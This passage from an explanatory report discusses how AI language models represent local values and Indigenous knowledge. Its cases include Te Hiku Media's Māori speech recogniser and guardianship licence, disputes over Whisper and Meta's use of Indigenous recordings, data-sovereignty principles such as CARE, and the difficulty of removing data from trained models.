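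Some of the collapse was toward a minority answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. The researchers describe this as a cautious option that is close to many people's answers. But always answering "somewhat" would have brought the models closer to people on average, because more than half of the respondents chose it.

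The researchers also warn that training can harm minorities within a country. Qwen2.5's alignment with the group of Nigerians whom the models matched least well fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The evidence is mixed, though, because three of the six models improved for this group when trained on all 14 countries. The only training that made all six worse left out the United States and Australia.

The researchers suggest that this happens because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. A network could in principle adjust its hidden states in a huge number of independent directions, but training tends to use only a few. If pretraining has already fixed most of the structure, training on survey answers has little room left for 14 sets of values, and the model keeps only the strongest patterns. To look for signs of this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for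 every question. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of those neurons were still in the top 100 after training, and the models used a smaller set of neurons overall.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, as the researchers say. A model that gives everyone the same answer would probably use fewer neurons whatever the cause, so the narrower activity may be a result of the flattening. Training that rewards the single most likely answer may be enough to explain the flattening. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on the share of people in each country who chose each option. If the answers became more diverse again, the training target would be a more likely cause than a lack of room in the network.

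### What each stage needs

For pretraining, the experiments support using native text to teach idioms and local facts, and adding translated text where native text is scarce. The native text can come late in training, since both the Indonesian and the Basque models benefited from it after learning mostly from other text. Developers also need separate scores for local and general questions, because an overall average would have hidden both the gain and the loss in the Basque results.

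Post-training can make it easier for a model to use knowledge it already has, but it needs people who can tell when a confident answer is wrong. Having local speakers write the examples could plausibly help, but this hasn't been tested. For opinions, developers would have to train on the range of answers within each country rather than one typical answer, then check that the model still reproduces both the differences between countries and the disagreements within them.

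None of this helps with knowledge that nobody has written down. There may be no written account of how a community settles a boundary dispute, which plants people gather to treat a fever, or when a younger brother may interrupt an older one. People have never needed to explain some of this knowledge, because everyone around them already has it, and they teach some of it only by doing. A model could learn it only if someone recorded it first, and the people who have it might not agree to that.

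## Indigenous knowledge and data sovereignty

Even when Indigenous knowledge has been recorded, the people it belongs to may not want a company to train a model on it, so its absence from a model is not always a flaw to fix. The evidence in this dispute comes from case reports, legal texts and public statements. It shows what communities want and what some of them have built, but includes few measurements of what knowledge models contain.

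### Oral and restricted knowledge

Nobody wrote down te reo Māori, the Māori language, before the early 1800s. Earlier generations kept their knowledge in carvings, tattoos and memorised genealogies, according to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022). *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) attributes today's shortage of Māori text to the late start of writing and to the long effort to replace the language with English. Leoni and colleagues work at Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand.

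Other knowledge depends on a place or a practice, and a written account may lose much of it. A sentence about where people gather shellfish may leave out which families have the right to gather them, and that right may matter more to those families than the location.

Some written or recorded knowledge is restricted to certain people. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that Māori widely consider *whakapapa* sacred. The word covers genealogy, DNA and knowledge that connects people with ancestral mountains, rivers, plants and animals.

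A developer who finds no text about a ceremony can't tell whether nobody has recorded it or its owners have refused to share it. If nobody has recorded it, funding for recording and transcription may help. If elders have refused, the best response from a model is "I don't know", with a suggestion to ask someone entitled to explain. A multiple-choice exam can't give credit for that response, so a question that every model fails may be one that models shouldn't be able to answer.

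Refusing to share knowledge with technology companies can also harm the community. Te Hiku warns in its article that people sometimes guard knowledge so closely that it no longer reaches their own descendants. A community that withholds its stories from a company still has to teach them to younger generations.

### What Indigenous data sovereignty claims

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have authority over the collection, use and ownership of data about them, their languages and their knowledge. Its main legal source is article 31 of the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The article gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines, seeds, oral traditions and games, and a right to the intellectual property in all of these.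 The declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends largely on national law.

Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024) argue in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* that Indigenous peoples are rights-holders rather than stakeholders like industry partners or charities. This means they can refuse, whereas a company can consult stakeholders and then overrule them.

The best-known guidelines for putting this into practice are the CARE principles, which Stephanie Russo Carroll and other researchers set out in 2020. The table applies each principle to an archive of elders' recordings.

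| Principle | What it asks about the archive |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Will the speakers' community gain from what others build with the recordings? |
| Authority to control | Who can grant, limit or refuse access? |
| Responsibility | What do the users owe the community, such as training for its own engineers? |
| Ethics | Could the use harm the community, now or in later generations? |

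CARE responds to FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive with a public catalogue, a standard file format and clear terms of use would satisfy FAIR even if the elders' families had never heard of the archive. CARE goes beyond the condition of the data to consider the people it came from and what others do with it.

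The two sets of principles are compatible, because FAIR does not require an archive to give everyone access to its material. An archive can list a recording in its public catalogue while allowing only the speaker's family to listen to it.

Canadian First Nations have their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession, known as OCAP. Possession matters because whoever holds the files can copy them, regardless of who owns them under an agreement.

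Most law protects individuals and companies rather than groups. Copyright in a recording often belongs to the person or organisation that made it, and it covers the recording, not the knowledge in it. New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, according to Kukutai, and communities there still have few enforceable rights to knowledge they own together.

Some communities instead use labels that set out their conditions for access and use. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached Traditional Knowledge labels to 1890 wax-cylinder recordings held by the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, so they help only with institutions that want to respect them.

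### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes, or *iwi*, and has broadcast from the town of Kaitaia since 1990. Its staff recorded interviews with elders, community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses. In 2014 they launched a website for this material, which matters because 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the Far North. They later began transcribing interviews to explain local expressions to listeners, but the work was so slow that they decided to build a program to transcribe them.

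A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. The staff first explained to elders that they wanted to transcribe voices like theirs, and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. They needed far more speech than the elders could provide, so they then ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, which Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, say they used to build the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori.

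#### A licence based on guardianship

The Kōrero Māori readers contributed recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from, without owning them. It handles requests for access according to Māori custom and passes any benefit back to the source. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists building Māori capability among the licence's aims.

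Outside developers can use some of Te Hiku's tools through a programming interface, which lets their software send in speech and get results back without receiving the model or the recordings. Kukutai reports that developers must first sign a binding agreement not to use the interface for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of Māori text or speech. The agreement gives Te Hiku a legal claim against signatories who break it, but not against people who copy Māori audio from the web without ever signing.

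Consent is harder to establish for the archive's older recordings, because many of the elders in them have died and nobody could have asked them in the 1990s about training an AI model. Under the licence, present-day guardians judge what would respect the elders. That seems more reasonable than treating the dead as having agreed to everything or to nothing, but it depends on the families trusting the guardians.

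#### When a better score hid a worse model

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

According to Leoni and colleagues, Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as its training audio grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Te Hiku also switched to a newer model design, so the extra audio doesn't account for all of the improvement. The figures compare the model only with its earlier versions, on a test that Te Hiku made, so they don't show whether it is better than large companies' models.

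One update reduced the error rate but made the model worse at transcribing the local dialect. Many Far North speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though everyone spells it the same way. The earlier models had always handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which means nothing.

An overall error rate can hide such a loss. Suppose, for example, that a test has 900 words of general Māori and 100 of Far North speech. The old model makes 135 errors on the general Māori and 10 on the Far North speech, for an overall rate of 14.5 per cent. The new model makes 72 and 20, so the overall rate falls to 9.2 per cent even though errors on Far North speech have doubled.

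Te Hiku's language specialists noticed the problem when they read the transcripts, and the team held back the model's release. They suspected the cause was 930 hours of added English audio, in which an "h" sound nearly always goes with the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied Kōrero Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between languages. This fixed the dialect problem, and the overall error rate fell further.

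The team changed several things at once and didn't isolate the English audio as the cause. But the episode is good evidence for having local people judge a model before its release, because a company that looked only at the average would have shipped the update. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a model has local knowledge, since a program can accurately transcribe a story about an ancestor but be unable to answer a question about it.

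### The objection to Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser for dozens of languages, in September 2022. It trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours were Māori. That is 0.2 per cent of the total but more than four times what Kōrero Māori collected in ten days.

*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, asking where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to build on that data and release the result. OpenAI did not respond when the news site Context requested comment for its article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023).

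Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that generative AI could certainly help revive Indigenous languages. But he was concerned that an outside organisation might release a Māori model without regard for bias or intellectual property. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Jones believes Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant, Siri, speaks their language.

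A defender of Whisper could answer that leaving Māori out would deny its speakers a useful free tool, which is a serious point. They could also say that the audio was already public, but this argument is weaker, because people who put a recording online for relatives in another city have agreed to let others listen, not to let a company train on it. Te Hiku's supporters would say that even if every uploader had agreed, one person can't consent for everyone who shares the language.

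The First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, with the researcher Aidan Pine, make a similar complaint about Meta in their statement *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026). Meta built artificial voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings published by Faith Comes By Hearing. The statement says this apparently broke the publisher's terms, and that Meta released the voices without the speakers' knowledge or permission. It calls on companies to get consent from both the copyright holder and the community, so the publisher's permission alone would not have been enough.

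### Masakhane and the right to refuse

Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers, builds datasets and tools for African languages. Chenai Chair, who leads its African Languages Hub, says in AI Now Institute's *Linguistic diversity* (2026) that people once laughed when African researchers talked about AI. Now that companies see new markets, they want data in many of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Chair worries that governments could use improved language tools for surveillance, and that choosing some languages over others could worsen political tensions.

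Chair also describes asking an AI system about a name it had produced. The name sounded familiar, but when Chair asked which language it came from, the system could only reply that it sounded African. The syllables belonged to no language, and the system had learned what African names sound like without learning the names themselves.

Masakhane works with volunteers, but Chair says community consent is difficult in practice. Younger people sometimes want to record their language because it connects them with their family, while their elders say "absolutely not". In some places a chief or village headman must approve the work, and local norms may keep women from participating. Speech data collected there could represent men much better than women, even if the community's leaders approved the project.

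Chair explicitly leaves open the question of who owns a language, but calls for official language councils to take part in the discussion. If a community refuses a project, Chair recommends recording the refusal and not going ahead. This rule is clear when the whole community agrees, but it doesn't cover disagreements within a community, such as when grandchildren want the recordings and their grandparents don't.

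Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a speech project for emergency alerts that spreads the decision among more people. Traditional authorities lead monthly committees that include women's leaders, young people and religious leaders. The members may still disagree, but it is harder for a single headman to speak for everyone.

### Open release or community control

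One argument for open release is that some people need services now. Microsoft, which supports language work in the Canadian territory of Nunavut, argues that language determines who gets to use AI. A well-protected archive doesn't help a patient who speaks only an Indigenous language if the hospital's software doesn't work in that language. Open data and models let any developer try to fix this, including one the community has never met.

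If a community keeps its knowledge out of a model, the model will still answer questions about the community using what it learned from missionaries, tourists and anthropologists, and these may be the only accounts it has. An article in the United Nations' *UN Chronicle* (2026) warns that poor representation in training data may reduce thousands of distinct communities to a few stereotypes.

Supporters of control reply that openness doesn't guarantee good service. The Canadian statement says that US emergency services sent out garbled disaster information in Alaska Native languages, and that people believed it was machine-translated. It also describes books of false vocabulary for Indigenous languages, sold online under invented authors' names. In a language with a handful of fluent speakers, few people can catch such mistakes, and learners may repeat them.

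They also argue that openness mainly benefits those with the means to use it. Te Hiku's licence acknowledges the importance of open-source technology but says most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from it. A large company can download a free Māori dataset and sell a product built on it back to Māori schools, while a small Māori firm can do much less with the same files.

This is in some tension with Te Hiku's own methods, since its first recogniser used DeepSpeech, a free design from Mozilla. But Mozilla was publishing software that its engineers had written to share, whereas publishing recordings can expose the people recorded and their families.

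#### The cost of keeping control

*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, shows how hard it is for a community to build its own language model. The researchers regard an outside model's fluency in Māori as a loss of sovereignty over the language. To find an alternative, they adapted older open models on hardware they could keep on campus. Many of the pages labelled as Māori in one widely used web collection were of poor quality or in another language.

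The results were weak. After training on a mixture of theses, translations and machine-translated examples, Meta's Llama 2 started to answer a question about the benefits of school, then repeated the word *momo* ("type") over and over. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But training a model from scratch is still far too expensive. According to the report, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips costing $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million for the chips alone.

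Te Hiku's success shows that a community can control its data and still build good technology, but few communities have its advantages, which included a 30-year archive, government funding and a language with many speakers. A people with 50 elderly speakers and no archive may have to choose between working with an outside partner and having no tool.

Even a finished language tool may depend on the companies whose systems it runs on. At an Internet Governance Forum session, *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025), a speaker who had worked for 20 years on technology for the Sámi languages of northern Europe said that companies such as Apple and Microsoft often block outside language tools.

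A separate Waikato project lets people use an artificial Māori voice without getting a copy of the model. Te Taka Keegan and the student Kingsley Eng built the voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from roughly 2,200 recorded sentences. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reports that Google paid for some of the work with an unrestricted award. Keegan decided not to release the model publicly and began discussing its guardianship with the recorded speaker's three tribes, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). A New Zealand company donated web hosting and a year of computing power, but computing will need funding after that.

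Control also works badly if only careful companies respect it, because they will leave the language out while others scrape whatever they can find and publish poor tools. The Canadian statement tries to address this by advising communities to block automated copying, publish terms of use and consider restricting some material. Those steps may slow scrapers, but they also make the material harder for distant relatives to reach.

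#### Disagreement within communities

Indigenous technologists disagree about how far to cooperate with AI companies. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, says data should stay in Māori hands instead of going to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Dan Te Whenua Walker wants Māori to help shape AI, not just consume it (Tukaki, 2026, *Who Owns the Future?*). Māori could do both by building the systems themselves, but the two positions conflict when the only way to shape a system is to give its owner data.

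AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) collects several arguments from activists in Mexico who question whether a language needs AI at all. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, rejects the idea that a language revives once a machine learns it, because parents keep a language alive by speaking it to their children. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist, points out that governments like to fund storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or the courts. Aguilar Gil says all languages have an equal right to be used everywhere. She would not dispute their inclusion in AI if the technology were a shared good, but she objects to using them to benefit companies.

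People might disagree much less about this if they decided separately about each kind of material. Everyday speech is enough to train a program to caption a news bulletin, and it contains little that a community would want to protect. Genealogies and ceremonies add almost nothing to that task and carry most of the risk. But real recordings mix the two, and an elder talking about the weather may go on to name an ancestor. Te Hiku's specialists review audio before it enters a training set, which is slow but lets them remove material that isn't open to everyone. Sorting the data would not be enough for someone like Martínez, who also wants the community to own the code.

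### Withdrawing knowledge from a trained model

The Canadian statement calls for consent that continues throughout a project, so a community can withdraw it later. An archivist can then simply delete the file, but a trained model has no such file to delete. Each of the model's internal numbers reflects many texts or recordings, so nobody can find the numbers that hold a particular story and erase them.

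The reliable way to remove data from a trained model is to train it again without that data. In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell asked OpenAI to work with Māori on how others may use their data, then retrain and re-release Whisper without the Māori audio. Someone replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version and pointed to the multilingual one. To remove the 1,381 hours of Māori audio completely, OpenAI would have to repeat the training on the other 678,619 hours. Māori who use Whisper would also lose a tool. mmitchell did not claim to speak for Māori and called their own understanding of guardianship "likely botched".

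Another method, called unlearning, takes less computation and trains a model to stop giving certain answers. But the model may still hold the knowledge, and further training can sometimes bring the answers back. Neither method changes the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. These limits are a strong reason to settle consent before training, particularly for knowledge that a community considers sacred.

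Another option is to keep such knowledge out of the training data and store it in a database that a model can search for authorised users. Deleting an entry removes it from future answers. The Māori company Āhau already offers the storage part. According to Kukutai, its app encrypts family histories on users' own devices or on a computer belonging to their kinship group, so Āhau keeps no copy. But if a family connected such a database to a commercial chatbot, the entries the chatbot retrieved would pass through its company's computers. To avoid that, the family would need its own model, which would have the limits that the Waikato researchers ran into.

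### Proposals from 2026

On 21 October 2026, UNESCO published conclusions from a meeting it held in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research group. The conclusions include a proposal for data commons, in which a community sets shared rules for who may use its language data, how, and for whose benefit. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) stresses that the proposal is not binding and that a technology company helped convene the talks.

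The same three organisations are starting a six-month programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects. According to the Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, the programme offers mentoring, training and help with proposals, which the teams then present to possible funders. It doesn't guarantee funding, although most communities can't pay for computers and staff over many years on their own.

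The rules of a data commons can differ from one community to the next. Verhulst, Harris and colleagues report in *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that Indigenous experts at an August webinar warned that a single governance model would become a way to pressure communities from above. The drawback of different rules for each community is that a developer working with 200 languages might face 200 sets of them. Large companies can manage that, but a volunteer project may give up.

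In July, a working group of the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a more multilingual internet, asked what data a language needs for different kinds of AI tool. *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) presents the group's answer as a set of steps from which communities choose their own goal, such as making a language searchable, building a translator or supporting more advanced tools. The coalition insists that translation is not the same as representing a people's knowledge, and it includes ownership and consent in the framework. It plans to turn the framework into a practical toolkit.

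This could help a community avoid giving away more than it needs to. A community that only wants searchable text, for example, has no reason to hand over recordings of ceremonies. But CODI also describes its work as finding out how to prevent a language from disappearing in a world of AI, which is close to the belief Martínez criticises. A dataset can make a language available to machines without increasing the number of children who speak it.

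Both proposals help communities that want to take part, but neither requires companies to check whether a community has refused. A public register of refusals, in the spirit of Chair's rule, would at least let developers know whether material is unavailable because a community has withheld it or because none exists. Someone would have to decide who may sign on behalf of a language's speakers, and the register would have to describe what is off limits without revealing it.
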